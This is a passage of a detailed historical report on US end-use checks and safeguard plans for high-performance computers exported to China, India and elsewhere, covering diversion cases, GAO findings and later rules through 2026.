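The same solution was harder to apply to China. The three European governments had export controls similar to the American ones and little reason to hide a diversion. In China, the buyer that worried Washington was often part of the state, such as a military institute or a company that the defense authorities controlled. Washington could have relied less on a report from a Chinese ministry than on one from a British ministry, because the Chinese ministry might be vouching for another arm of its own government.

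China also lost little by refusing checks. The House Select Committee pointed out that the United States had kept approving computer exports to China and that sales had grown.

### Sales to China while no checks were allowed

The committee found that companies exported 23 computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a license in 1996 and 123 in 1997. Exporters planned to send another 434, worth about $97 million, in the first three quarters of 1998. Counting another 23 exported under individual licenses, the committee concluded that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996.

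That total is best read as an upper limit. The 23 licenses went back to 1994, and the 434 machines were ones that companies had told the government they planned to sell, though some of those sales never went ahead. Commerce later recorded 191 exports to China in the year ending November 1998. If that count was complete, fewer than half of the 434 had left the United States by then.

Even by the lower figures, sales grew quickly. GAO had counted only 77 machines for China in the 21 months to September 1997. About 77 percent of the machines reported between September 1997 and September 1998 were modest, rated below 4,000 MTOPS.

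American officials would have had good reason to visit the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which bought one of the larger machines. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, Silicon Graphics shipped the academy a 16-processor Power Challenge XL without a license in the spring of 1996. The computer ran at about 6,000 MTOPS, and a World Bank loan paid for it. The academy oversaw institutes that did missile and military research, and in the 1970s it had helped develop the flight computer for the DF-5, a nuclear missile that could reach American cities. Joseph Dinucci, Silicon Graphics' head of corporate marketing, said the company was "very comfortable" with the sale.

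The academy made the computer available to major scientific institutes across the country, so American officials could not tell from the buyer's name who was using it. Silicon Graphics also planned to expand it to 36 processors and more than 13,000 MTOPS, above the 7,000-MTOPS limit for unlicensed civilian sales. Without access to the computer, officials could not count its processors.

### The Sun Microsystems case

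The United States recovered one diverted computer from China in these years, a Sun E5000 server that Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems, had sent to an institute in Changsha. The server's performance was about 2,700 MTOPS, according to a later rating by the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), so the sale needed a license only if the buyer was military.

A Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory specializing in parallel processing first bought the server in late December 1996. By the time the reseller forwarded it, around March 19, 1997, the server belonged to the Changsha institute. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, published that July, described the destination as a military research facility 800 miles from Beijing.

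The people involved gave several accounts of the sale. Commerce later charged that on March 31 a Sun subsidiary in Hong Kong caused a false statement to reach the department's investigators. The statement named the buyer as "China Scientific Inst." and the use as "city electricity". In June the reseller told Sun it had understood that the Changsha institute was a teaching institution in "Wuhan Province", under the Ministry of Education. Wuhan is actually a city in Hubei province, and Changsha is the capital of neighboring Hunan. The reseller suggested that Sun ask the institute for details.

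Frank Deliberti, the Commerce enforcement official who had asked the US embassy about the institute, told Sun what he had learned, and Sun began trying to get the server back. China's Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation first denied that the institute had military ties, then told the embassy that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation. Yuanwang reportedly belonged to China's Commission on Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense. The ministry also said that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties and that the end-use statements were fictitious.

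Commerce evidently believed the institute existed. It charged the reseller with forwarding the server to the institute, which it called a military end user. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003), the institute offered courses in missile and rocket technology. The settlements also barred the companies from dealing with the institute for a year, which would have been pointless if it did not exist. The ministry's shifting answers matter because, a year later, China put the same ministry in charge of the checks.

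Americans had no right to enter the institute, so officials worked through the seller and diplomats. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright reportedly raised the matter with the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, in June. In mid-September the State Department announced that China was asking to return the computer. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997) reported that the department's spokesman, James Foley, praised China's cooperation and said it "viewed this as a legal transaction" but understood American concerns. According to the House Select Committee, China's trade ministry maintained that the government would not help recover the computer and had merely helped two private parties clear up a misunderstanding. The computer reached the United States on November 6.

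The ministry's version allowed China to give up the computer without accepting that American law applied to it in Hunan. China also had reasons to be helpful that autumn, as Presidents Clinton and Jiang were preparing to meet and many observers thought China wanted to revive a dormant 1985 agreement on nuclear cooperation. Neither China nor Russia was subject to a right of inspection, but Russia kept its machines for almost two more years. The outcomes differed because of what each government wanted from Washington and how much it wanted the computers.

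William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, said the case showed the system worked. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials discovered the diversion only because congressional committees asked them to investigate. Both claims could be partly true. The false statement of March 31 shows that Commerce was asking questions within two weeks of delivery, but it does not show why.

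The penalties came in December 2003, nearly seven years after the sale. Automated Systems paid $22,000, the maximum for two violations, without admitting or denying the charges. Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle 24 charges, some of which concerned computers for the Egyptian army and breaches of license conditions. All the fines fell on the sellers, and American authorities had no comparable way to punish a Chinese buyer. Sellers also paid the fines in earlier cases listed by the House Select Committee. New World Transtechnology, a Texas company, paid a $10,000 criminal fine for shipping computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992, and Digital Creations of New Jersey paid $800,000 over another illegal export.

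### The June 1998 arrangement

China first agreed to checks in a memorandum of understanding between its trade ministry and the Commerce Department. The arrangement applied to computers exported on or after June 26, 1998, the day after President Clinton arrived in China for a state visit. It covered all kinds of controlled exports, and according to GAO it was not legally binding.

The House Select Committee described five Chinese conditions for computer checks:

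- China treated an American request for a check as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry, not American officials, would carry out any check.
- US embassy and consulate staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
- China would allow no check more than six months after the computer arrived.

Commerce usually waited four to eight months after delivery before asking for a visit, but under China's six-month limit, any request made after six months would come too late. China also controlled the schedule, so it could let a request expire without refusing it.

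The committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". Outsiders could not judge them, because the Clinton administration told it that China would object to publication and that the committee's report could not describe the terms further. The committee wrote that China "insists", "argues" and "takes the view", so it may have been describing China's reading of the memorandum rather than provisions that both governments had accepted.

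GAO gave the same five points, in almost the same words, in testimony to the Senate in May 2000. It may have taken the wording from the committee, but its staff had reviewed the memorandum and discussed it with Commerce's lawyers for GAO's 1999 report, so the committee is unlikely to have badly misdescribed the terms.

Commerce's account was more favorable. Iain Baird, a deputy assistant secretary, said that the Chinese ministry did the checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. He and the committee agreed that the ministry ran the visits, but differed over whether an American could expect to attend or could do so only if invited. Reinsch said that China was willing to issue the certificates that would allow checks on more computers, although the Chinese office responsible reportedly had only five staff.

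Later checks gave each side some support. The number of checks in China rose from one in the first reporting year to 46 in the second, so the arrangement had some use. But Reinsch himself complained at the end of 1999 that an importing country could choose which computers to show, and the committee's list of conditions gave China that power. An American attaché who attended a visit to a bank learned little about the research institutes China had left off the schedule.

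### End-user certificates and the computers left out

China's consent also depended on an end-user certificate, a statement from the Chinese trade ministry confirming who would use an imported item. Commerce could ask the ministry for a check if the sale had a certificate, since sales without one did not meet the terms of the arrangement.

American rules did not at first require exporters to get the certificate for computers they could ship without a license. On January 14, 1999, Commerce published a rule requiring exporters to obtain the certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to China, with or without a license, and to report the information to the Bureau of Export Administration. The rule applied only to computers shipped after February 11, more than seven months after the arrangement began.

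GAO's figures show how few of the first year's exports to China qualified for a visit:

| Computers exported to China, November 18, 1997, to November 17, 1998 | Number |
|---|---|
| Shipped before the June 1998 arrangement | 105 |
| Shipped later, but without an end-user certificate | 82 |
| Request for a check pending | 3 |
| Checked | 1 |
| Total | 191 |

Both governments were responsible for this result. China refused checks of the 105 earlier machines, again citing sovereignty. The 82 later machines were not covered because Commerce had accepted an arrangement that depended on certificates before it required exporters to obtain them. Only four of the 191 sales could show whether China would honor a proper request. The single check in the first year therefore reflects how little the arrangement covered and is little evidence of how China applied it.

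The six-month limit made the gap permanent, because even if exporters had later sought the missing certificates, the last of the 82 computers would have passed the limit by about the middle of 1999. More computers must have left without certificates between November 1998 and February 1999, but GAO's figures end before that period.

Commerce told GAO that asking China to let it see any of these machines would be futile and a poor use of its staff, and that many such computers would no longer need licenses under the higher limits President Clinton had announced in July 1999. GAO accepted the point about the limits but replied that the law still required a check of every machine.

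The certificate had some value even when no visit followed. It put the Chinese government on record about who the buyer was, so a later diversion would reveal a false official statement as well as a dishonest customer. It also gave the ministry another way to control checks, because a computer could not qualify for one until the ministry had issued the certificate.

### The 2004 understanding

Chinese officials frustrated Commerce's inspection teams for years after the 1998 arrangement, according to the State Department's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004 the two governments exchanged letters on a new End-Use Visit Understanding for controlled dual-use goods. The understanding specified procedures for visits and set up consultations on any problems, according to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American summary of that month's trade talks.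 The summary does not describe the procedures, so it is unclear which of the 1998 conditions still applied.

The Americans presented the new terms as the solution to "a long-standing issue", implicitly admitting that the first arrangement had not worked well. Kenneth Juster, who had succeeded Reinsch as under secretary, told Congress in May that the new terms would let his department make more than 20 high-priority inspections and that some had already begun. In October he told reporters that American teams were keeping to the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. Juster was assessing his own department's agreement after six months, but he described American teams visiting sites on a fixed timetable, which the 1998 terms had not provided for.

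Juster also said openly that the United States could license exports more flexibly to a country that gave inspectors the access they needed, but not to one that denied or obstructed it. American officials expected the understanding to increase high-technology sales to China. In the 1990s China had received more computers each year while refusing visits, so it had little to gain by allowing them until Juster offered more flexible licensing in return.

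Cooperation was still incomplete in 2006. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *United States-China High Technology and Strategic Trade Cooperation* (2006), the two commerce ministries reported progress but agreed that "full implementation" of the 2004 understanding was essential to expanding trade. Chinese certificates, which took time, also remained part of the system. The Bureau's *China High Technology Trade* describes an agreement signed in Chengdu in November 2011 that included a promise to shorten the Chinese ministry's reviews.

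Some of the missed visits were the Americans' fault. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* reported that nobody had made the post-delivery checks required by five licenses for China. The inspector general did not blame China and recommended that the bureau's own enforcement staff keep track of such conditions. In Hong Kong, which the Sun server had passed through, the inspectors had spent visits on goods that anyone could send on to China without a license instead of on goods that needed one.

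### Penalties for blocked checks, and the position in 2026

By October 2022 visits on the Chinese mainland had lapsed again. The Commerce Department responded with a rule that set two deadlines. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after the request, the department could put the company concerned on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using license exceptions for sales to that company. If the government prevented the check for another 60 days, the department could move the company to the Entity List, where buyers need a license for American goods and often cannot get one.

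China could still refuse a visit under the rule, but a refusal now hurt the Chinese company that wanted American goods, which gave that company a reason to press its government to allow the check. The 1997 law gave buyers no such reason. When a visit was refused, Commerce only explained the refusal in its annual report to Congress, and the buyer could order another computer.

The number of checks rose sharply in the following year. The table gives figures from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) for exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong together:

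| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Fiscal 2023 began on October 1, 2022, just before the new rule, so the jump from 62 checks to 238 would be expected if the penalties worked. It does not prove that they did, because China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which made travel easier, and the auditors did not explain the change. The figures include Hong Kong, so they do not show how many visits took place on the mainland during the lapse.

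In 2023 officials checked only about one export in 8,000, a far smaller share than in the computer program of the 1990s. But most of the 2023 exports were ordinary goods that the law did not require officials to check.

The problems the auditors found in June 2026 were mainly inside the Bureau of Industry and Security. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in the bureau's records, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. Those 23 checks were for goods worth about $1.75 million, but the published audit redacts what the goods were, so readers cannot tell whether any were computers. Managers learned of the missed checks only when the auditors told them, partly because the bureau's case system could not send reminders.

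In the other 76 cases, the bureau had not closed the check on time, and half of these had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, the bureau had not put the Chinese parties in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, so they could apply for more American goods without the extra screening that a failed check was supposed to bring. The bureau added them to the list or opened inquiries after the audit, and in May 2026 it accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer supervision.

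## What could a visit show about how a computer was used?

Officials who got into a building used a Commerce Department checklist for computer checks. Its items concerned whether the computer was there, who controlled it, and what it had been running. The table matches the items, as GAO listed them in 1999, to these three questions.

| Inspectors had to find out | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|
| The serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded the machine | Presence |
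| The location, with a full address and a contact's name if the owner had resold or transferred the machine | Presence |
| Whether the use fit the stated purpose | Use |
| Whether anyone had remote access, and if so who and why | Control and use |
| Whether the area was secure, and whether the security suited the work done there | Control |
| Signs of military ownership or operation, or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Control and use |

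An inspector could see whether a computer was there, but had to ask questions and use some judgment to find out who controlled it. The inspector could see very little of what the computer had been running.

### Serial numbers, upgrades and location

An inspector could use the serial number to confirm that a machine was the one exported and not a similar model, but the owner might since have made it faster by adding processors. The inspector could check for this by counting the processors if they knew how many the exporter had shipped.

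For its September 1998 review, GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, and the agencies provided no evidence that any had. But officials had made few checks. Embassy staff had checked 20 computers in the previous three years, and teams from Washington had visited 19 computer sites in 1997.

An owner could also get more speed without opening the machine, by linking it to others. In December 2000 GAO reported the objection that users could do this after delivery without the US government finding out. An inspector might notice the cables and switches, but checking serial numbers would not reveal the connection.

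If officials found the computer at the declared address, nobody had moved it as of that day. If the owner had sold it, officials could go to the new address next. But the address was weak evidence of who controlled the computer. A company could own a computer and rent out time on it, or let another organization's staff run it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, openly shared its Silicon Graphics machine with institutes across the country.

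### Stated purpose and remote access

An inspector had to rely mostly on the surroundings and the owner's explanations to judge whether a computer was being used for its stated purpose. At a bank this was fairly good evidence, since a server in the bank's data center, run by the bank's staff, was probably doing the bank's work. It was poor evidence at a research institute, because the stated purpose could be very broad and a general-purpose computer can switch programs in moments.

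The Sun server in Changsha, for example, was declared for the broad purpose of education and research. According to *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, another part of the 1999 Cox report, the reseller added that the institute would sometimes develop applications for outside projects. A visitor could have found students and teachers there, as described, even though some of the courses were in missile technology.

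The item on remote access covered people who could use the computer over a network without being in the building, or even in the country. An inspector could ask whether the computer had an outside connection and look at the list of accounts, but this would not establish whether the accounts were in the real users' names.

What a remote user could do also mattered. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. The definition appears in a version of BIS's standard license conditions from after April 2006. It excludes retrieving stored data and entering transactions in an approved program, as bank branches do. Under this definition, a single outside programmer could be a more serious concern than thousands of remote users at a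 bank, who might be no concern.

Even a computer's owner might not know what remote users were running. Some foreign researchers could use computers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, in some cases over the internet. The Cox report said that without an effective system for auditing the programs these researchers ran, the laboratories could not rule out that Chinese military or intelligence services were using the machines for weapons work. The committee was looking for security failures and did not show that any such use had occurred. An inspector visiting somebody else's machine was in a much weaker position than the laboratories, which had their own staff and some of the world's best computer specialists.

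### Security and signs of weapons work

Inspectors had to judge whether the security around a computer was appropriate or seemed "overly strict for a commercial facility". An insurance company with guards on every door, for example, might be sharing its building with someone else. Very loose security was also a problem, because outsiders could get to the machine.

Tight security was an ambiguous clue because the United States required it for some machines. The standard conditions for a licensed computer in a Tier 3 country required the owner to keep it in a secure facility, protect it against theft and unauthorized entry at all times, and arrange round-the-clock monitoring of its computer security. Guards and locked doors at such a site could mean only that the owner was following the rules. They were more suspicious around a computer shipped under a license exception, whose owner had accepted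 no such conditions, although banks and telephone companies also have their own reasons to lock up computers. An inspector therefore had to know how a computer had been exported to interpret the security around it.

Signs of military or weapons work were probably the most useful evidence a visit could provide. A sale to a military end user needed a license regardless of what programs the buyer ran, so an inspector who found an army institute operating an unlicensed machine had good reason to suspect a violation. Uniforms, name plates and the organization's other projects were all evidence of who controlled the computer.

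Visits worked best when the user was not hiding how the computer was used. A front company could keep an ordinary office and let military engineers in after the visit, and Commerce Department agents had no power to investigate abroad. An inspector also could not rule out that a real civilian institute occasionally did calculations for a weapons program.

### Why use was easy to conceal

Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was used. They believed that visiting officials could not determine a computer's use, partly because the visitors had received no training specific to computers. Other US officials agreed that the checks, as traditionally conducted, showed only that a computer was physically present.

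GAO did not describe any test of this claim, so it is expert opinion. But the officials came from laboratories that used such machines for weapons work, and the reasons for their view are clear. Running a prohibited program does not change how a computer looks. Before a visit, the owner can stop the program, copy its files to tape and delete them, or give it an innocent name. Even an inspector who saw the program running might not recognize it, because ordinary engineering uses much of the same mathematics as a weapons simulation.

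GAO said that verifying use was possible, for example by reviewing a computer's internal data, but would be costly and intrusive and would require sophisticated analysis by experts. It would be costly because working out what an unfamiliar program calculates can take far longer than a visit. It would be intrusive because the same data can include a bank's accounts or a carmaker's unreleased designs, which few owners would willingly show to a foreign government. The United States could ask for this access as a condition of an export license, but most of these computers had shipped without one.

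### An illustration: sampling a computer's jobs

The following numbers are invented to show how much difference internal records could make. Suppose that 5 percent of the jobs (single runs of a program) on a computer are prohibited, and that the inspector can always recognize a prohibited job. An inspector who looks at one job chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of finding a violation.

Now suppose the inspector has a complete and truthful log of past jobs and examines 60 of them at random. Each has a 95 percent chance of being innocent, so the chance that all 60 are innocent is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6 percent. The chance of finding at least one prohibited job is

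1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What the inspector examines | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| One random job | 5% |
| 60 random jobs from a complete, truthful log | 95% |
| The same, but only 1 percent of jobs are prohibited | 45% |
| The same as the 95% case, but the inspector recognizes only one prohibited job in ten | 26% |
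| The same as the 95% case, but the owner has deleted nine in ten of the prohibited entries | 27% |
| The same as the 95% case, but the owner has deleted all of them | 0% |

An untrained inspector therefore does about as badly with a perfect log as an expert does with one that the owner has mostly cleaned.

Advance warning can also keep a visit from revealing prohibited work. If the owner knows the date and pauses that work, an inspector who watches the computer that day will find nothing, whether the owner paused one job or 60. A truthful log would still show the earlier work, but the owner usually controls the log and, with advance warning, has time to edit it.

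Counting jobs can also mislead. A weapons simulation might be one job in a thousand yet take up half of the machine's time. An inspector who sampled 60 jobs at random would have only about a 6 percent chance of including it, but one who picked 60 random moments from the log and checked what was running at each would almost certainly find it.

The people at a site often had warning of a visit. When GAO staff wanted to see computer sites for the 1998 report, China refused them access to one of three in Beijing, and Russia required so much notice for another site that GAO could not fit the visit into its schedule. Under the 1998 arrangement with China, a Chinese ministry decided when a check took place.

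### What presence alone was worth

A visit that confirmed only that the right computer was in the right room still ruled out one kind of cheating, moving it to a weapons laboratory. GAO accepted this in the same report where it quoted the laboratory officials.

In the best-known cases of the 1990s, checking where the computers were and who had them would have been enough to detect the sales, without examining any software. The cover story for the IBM machines at Arzamas-16 named a Russian software firm as the end user, and a visit to the firm should have shown that the machines were not there. The Sun server was not at the Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory that first bought it. The Silicon Graphics servers were at the place the company had named as its customer, but that place was Chelyabinsk-70, so an inspector needed only to know whose building it was.

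These cases are not a fair sample, however. A visit can reveal that a computer is in the wrong place, and a minister can announce it publicly. If a civilian institute had secretly run weapons calculations on a computer that never moved, a visit would have produced a favorable result and the case would not be on any list.

The prospect of a visit may also have discouraged some buyers from passing computers on. A company that planned to transfer one to a military institute had to expect that an American might ask to see it, and that it would then have to produce the machine or explain where it was. The prospect of a visit did little to stop an owner from misusing a computer where it stood. Nobody appears to have measured the deterrent effect, and in January 2004 GAO said only that the checks "may have some deterrent value".

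### GAO's 2004 study

That remark comes from a review of 428 checks on dual-use goods of all kinds, which GAO carried out at Senator Jon Kyl's request. GAO read the officials' reports, surveyed the 35 agents who had recently made such trips (26 replied), and visited or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia. Its staff also watched one team make a check in Russia. GAO found three weaknesses besides the favorable ratings for goods that no agent had seen.

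The visits often did not confirm that owners were following the conditions on their licenses. Ninety-nine percent of the licenses for countries of concern had conditions. A typical condition might prohibit military use or forbid connecting a machine to a wide-area network without US permission. Agents frequently just asked whether the company was complying, and nine of the 25 companies said that officials had neither asked nor tried to check.

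Many owners could not have answered questions about their license conditions well. Only five of the 25 companies had a copy, and another 13 said they knew of the conditions but had nothing in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its license conditions, it produced the sales contract. Commerce expected exporters to pass on the conditions but did not require them to do so in writing.

Agents' lack of training was part of the same weakness. More than three-fourths of the agents who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Yet about two-thirds of them said it was easy to assess compliance with license conditions for digital computers.

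The agents were answering a different question from the Energy laboratories, so their answers don't necessarily contradict the laboratories' view. Some license conditions for a computer concern things a visitor can see, such as its location and whether it has a network connection. When GAO asked about information systems, including software, about three-fourths of the agents said compliance was either difficult to assess or equally easy and difficult. Agents without training may also overlook problems without realizing it, and 22 of the 26 said that more training in key technologies such as computers would help.

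GAO gave one example of how expertise could help a visit establish whether equipment was being used properly. In February 2003, engineers from the Defense and Commerce departments spent a day learning about a shipment of semiconductor manufacturing tools and how to tell whether the owner was using them properly. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had followed its license.

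GAO also found that some governments limited access. China restricted the number of checks each year. India had turned inspectors away from some sites, but in May 2003 it let them into every site they asked to see. Russia had always allowed the checks, although its government bodies sometimes wanted to approve a visit in advance. Hong Kong did not ask to be notified of the checks.

An unfavorable check also had few consequences. After 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, Commerce put 53 companies on its Watch List, and licensing officers reviewed those companies' next applications more closely. The list was not public, so a company might never learn it was listed, and the list cannot have been much of a deterrent. Listed companies could still get licenses. A senior Commerce official explained that an unfavorable check was the opinion of two individuals, while a licensing decision was agreed by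 several agencies. GAO wanted to count how many companies had failed a check and later received a license, but could not do so from Commerce's database.

Commerce generally accepted GAO's recommendations but not its conclusion. Julie Myers, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, wrote that checks had "a narrow focus." She said they were an effective way to verify that an item had reached the stated user for the stated use, and that GAO was wrong to judge them as a way of policing every license condition. She said they also informed later decisions. Commerce had recently refused a license because a check had found the end user illegally diverting crime control items to China. Commerce could also add a company that did not allow a check to the public Unverified List, which at that time served as a warning to exporters.

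GAO replied that Commerce's own June 2000 guidance called the checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. It added that Commerce officials had said they relied more on other sources, such as industry tips, when deciding on licenses. GAO left its conclusions unchanged but softened the report's title. The title of the draft Myers answered said the checks provided "little assurance" of proper use, and the published title said "limited assurance".

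Myers was right that one visit cannot ensure compliance with a license for years. But her narrower description still included confirming the stated use, which was the part of a computer check that inspectors were least able to do. GAO's findings apply only loosely to the computer checks of 1998, because they cover later years and items ranging from chemicals to cameras, and because many of the earlier computers had no license conditions to check. Still, the same Commerce office and the same kind of agents carried out both sets of visits.

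Commerce's new procedures required training before each trip, but GAO noted that only two agents had received it by December 2003. By June 2006, according to GAO, the department had carried out all three recommendations. It had revised its training and its checklist, and a new regulation required exporters to give end users the license conditions in writing. Agents now had to bring the conditions to each visit, and a visit counted as successful only if they could check that the owner was complying with them.

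## What closer monitoring was possible, and was it done?

In the 1980s, the United States sold supercomputers with a safeguard plan, which was more demanding than occasional visits. Under the plan, people at the site controlled who used the machine and kept records of what it ran. The 1996 export rules still listed 36 conditions that such a plan could include, but by 1998 the Commerce Department was reading none of the records and making none of the surprise inspections that the plans allowed.

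### The arrangement with Japan

American and Japanese companies were the only serious makers of supercomputers, so a buyer who disliked one country's conditions could buy from the other. In 1984 the two governments began coordinating their export controls under an arrangement that GAO called the "Supercomputer Regime".

After further talks in June 1991, White House press secretary Fitzwater (1991) said the arrangement would speed up sales to friendly countries. Sales to countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would require "strict safeguards against misuse", and the two governments would consult each other before each one, which was practical only while such sales were rare.

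The arrangement also depended on both countries wanting controls to start at about the same computer speed. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* quotes a State Department memo that proposed ending the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level. According to the memo, the United States might no longer need a joint regime if the new threshold was so high that American companies had almost no competition above it.

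### The Cray in New Delhi

India, which had not signed the treaty, wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine after a year of deadlock. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union.

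India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, which Washington considered too advanced. India settled for a lesser system in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India's center for medium-range weather forecasting (NCMRWF) received a one-processor XMP-14 and dedicated it on March 25, 1989, more than two years after a tentative agreement.

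Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that the United States sold the computer under strict conditions and kept it under "direct US security" until 1994. The United States also barred Indian space and nuclear researchers from using a Cray.

The best evidence that someone enforced the limits is a complaint in the Indian press. Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a repost of an older press article, describes Indian newspaper reports that aeronautical engineers who needed "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft were turned away from the weather center's computer. The Indian press called this American highhandedness, while Cray officials cited it as proof that the safeguards worked.

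Cray was defending its own sale, but the Indian reports opposed the restrictions and were unlikely to be biased in its favor. The engineers' case shows that the controls could keep out an unapproved user, which an ordinary visit could not do. But because the engineers had asked openly for access, their case is much weaker evidence that the controls could catch an approved user running a forbidden program under a harmless-sounding name.

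The restrictions also encouraged India to build its own machines. Martin and Raghuram reported that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defense research group developed supercomputers because they could not use a Cray.

The declared purpose of another disputed sale was weather forecasting. Time reported that five days before leaving office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray M92 over objections from the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies. Critics feared that China would use the computer to simulate nuclear reactions or share it with Iran.

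Unlike a weather center, some buyers could not let outsiders read their records. The Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a 2,625-MTOPS Cray that Israel's defense ministry wanted for making and breaking codes. In October 1995, experts from five American agencies voted against the sale because nobody could verify how a secret site used the machine. They worried that it might be used for work on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. The government later approved the sale, making an exception to the principle that a buyer must be open to checking.

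### The 36 conditions

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the rule that introduced the four tiers, most clearly describes what a full safeguard plan involved. After the agencies reviewed a license application, the bureau chose conditions from the list and told the exporter which applied. The end user signed the plan. The importing country's government certified it and promised to report evidence of problems, such as a change of ownership.

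The table covers the main types of monitoring.

| Condition | Evidence it could provide | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A secure building with round-the-clock supervision | Whether the machine had moved and who had entered | End user's security staff, guided by the exporter |
| Control of accounts, passwords and network links | Who was able to run programs | Security staff and exporter |
| Daily review of usage logs, kept for at least a year | Who had used the machine, when and for how long | Security staff, guided by the exporter |
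| Monthly reports | Changes in use, and how well the safeguards were working | Security staff and exporter |
| Quarterly audit | An outsider's view of the usage and the safeguards | Independent consultant |
| Short-notice inspection at least once a year | The programs, data and past logs themselves | US officials or exporter |
| Remote electronic monitoring | Work in progress, logs and security reports | Exporter |

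Some conditions applied to the programs. Users could write and change a program in "development mode", where security staff could inspect it. Before the program could run in "production mode", with the computer's full resources, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved use. Once it was certified, the user could not alter it. The system also recorded a statistical profile of each production job. If a forecasting program normally ran for two hours and one night ran for nine, for example, an inspector would have reason to ask why.

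Several conditions were meant to stop the computer's owner from rewriting its logs. Only the exporter's representatives could read or change the operating system's source code (the human-readable text of the software) or alter the password system. Only the exporter could maintain the computer, and its representatives kept the spare parts locked away. A skilled owner might still have found a way to falsify the records, but it would have had to tamper with software whose source code it could not read, on a machine that the exporter's engineers regularly opened.

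The owner's dependence on the exporter also gave the United States some power after delivery. If the owner broke the conditions, the bureau could stop shipments of spare parts. This was a serious threat to the owner of a Cray, who could not easily get parts elsewhere.

The bureau estimated that each usage or authorization log would take five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. If a site completed both logs every day, the paperwork would take about 67 hours a year. Paying guards, resident engineers and people who could understand the programs was the expensive part, and the estimate excludes it. The quarterly audit was the only expense the rule explicitly assigned, and the end user had to pay for it. The exporter had to supply its own representatives, although it could presumably recover the cost in the price.

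The plan had weaknesses in its design. The end user or its government chose the security staff. The auditor needed approval from both governments but was paid by the organization it was auditing. Only the exporter's staff had access to the remote monitoring link, so American officials would see the monitoring data only if the exporter passed it on.

These weaknesses would have mattered most at a weapons laboratory such as Arzamas-16, where the laboratory or its ministry would have chosen the guards. The exporter's engineers would have had to distinguish pollution models from weapons work in programs written by people who did both.

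Banks, insurers, reservation systems and some retail businesses usually qualified for fewer conditions, provided that the computer did nothing else.

### What Commerce actually did

Commerce could impose a safeguard plan only through a license, and few of the computers exported after January 1996 were exported under a license. Of the 185 that went to the five largest Tier 3 buyers by September 1997, at most 20 could have had a safeguard plan.

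GAO asked in 1998 what the government did to enforce the plans that existed. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans. GAO concluded that the government made only "limited efforts" to find out whether exporters and end users were following their license conditions.

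The U.S. House Select Committee repeated these findings the next year, citing GAO, so its account does not independently confirm them. But the findings are based on what the responsible officials said about their own work, and those officials had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

Commerce could not independently check whether exporters were following the plans, because it had given up the three methods that would have let it compare an exporter's account with the computer's own records. GAO did not report that exporters were neglecting the plans, and some may have read the logs carefully. An owner might still have behaved better because a log existed, but that effect would fade once the owner realized that no official ever asked to see one.

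### The exporter as monitor

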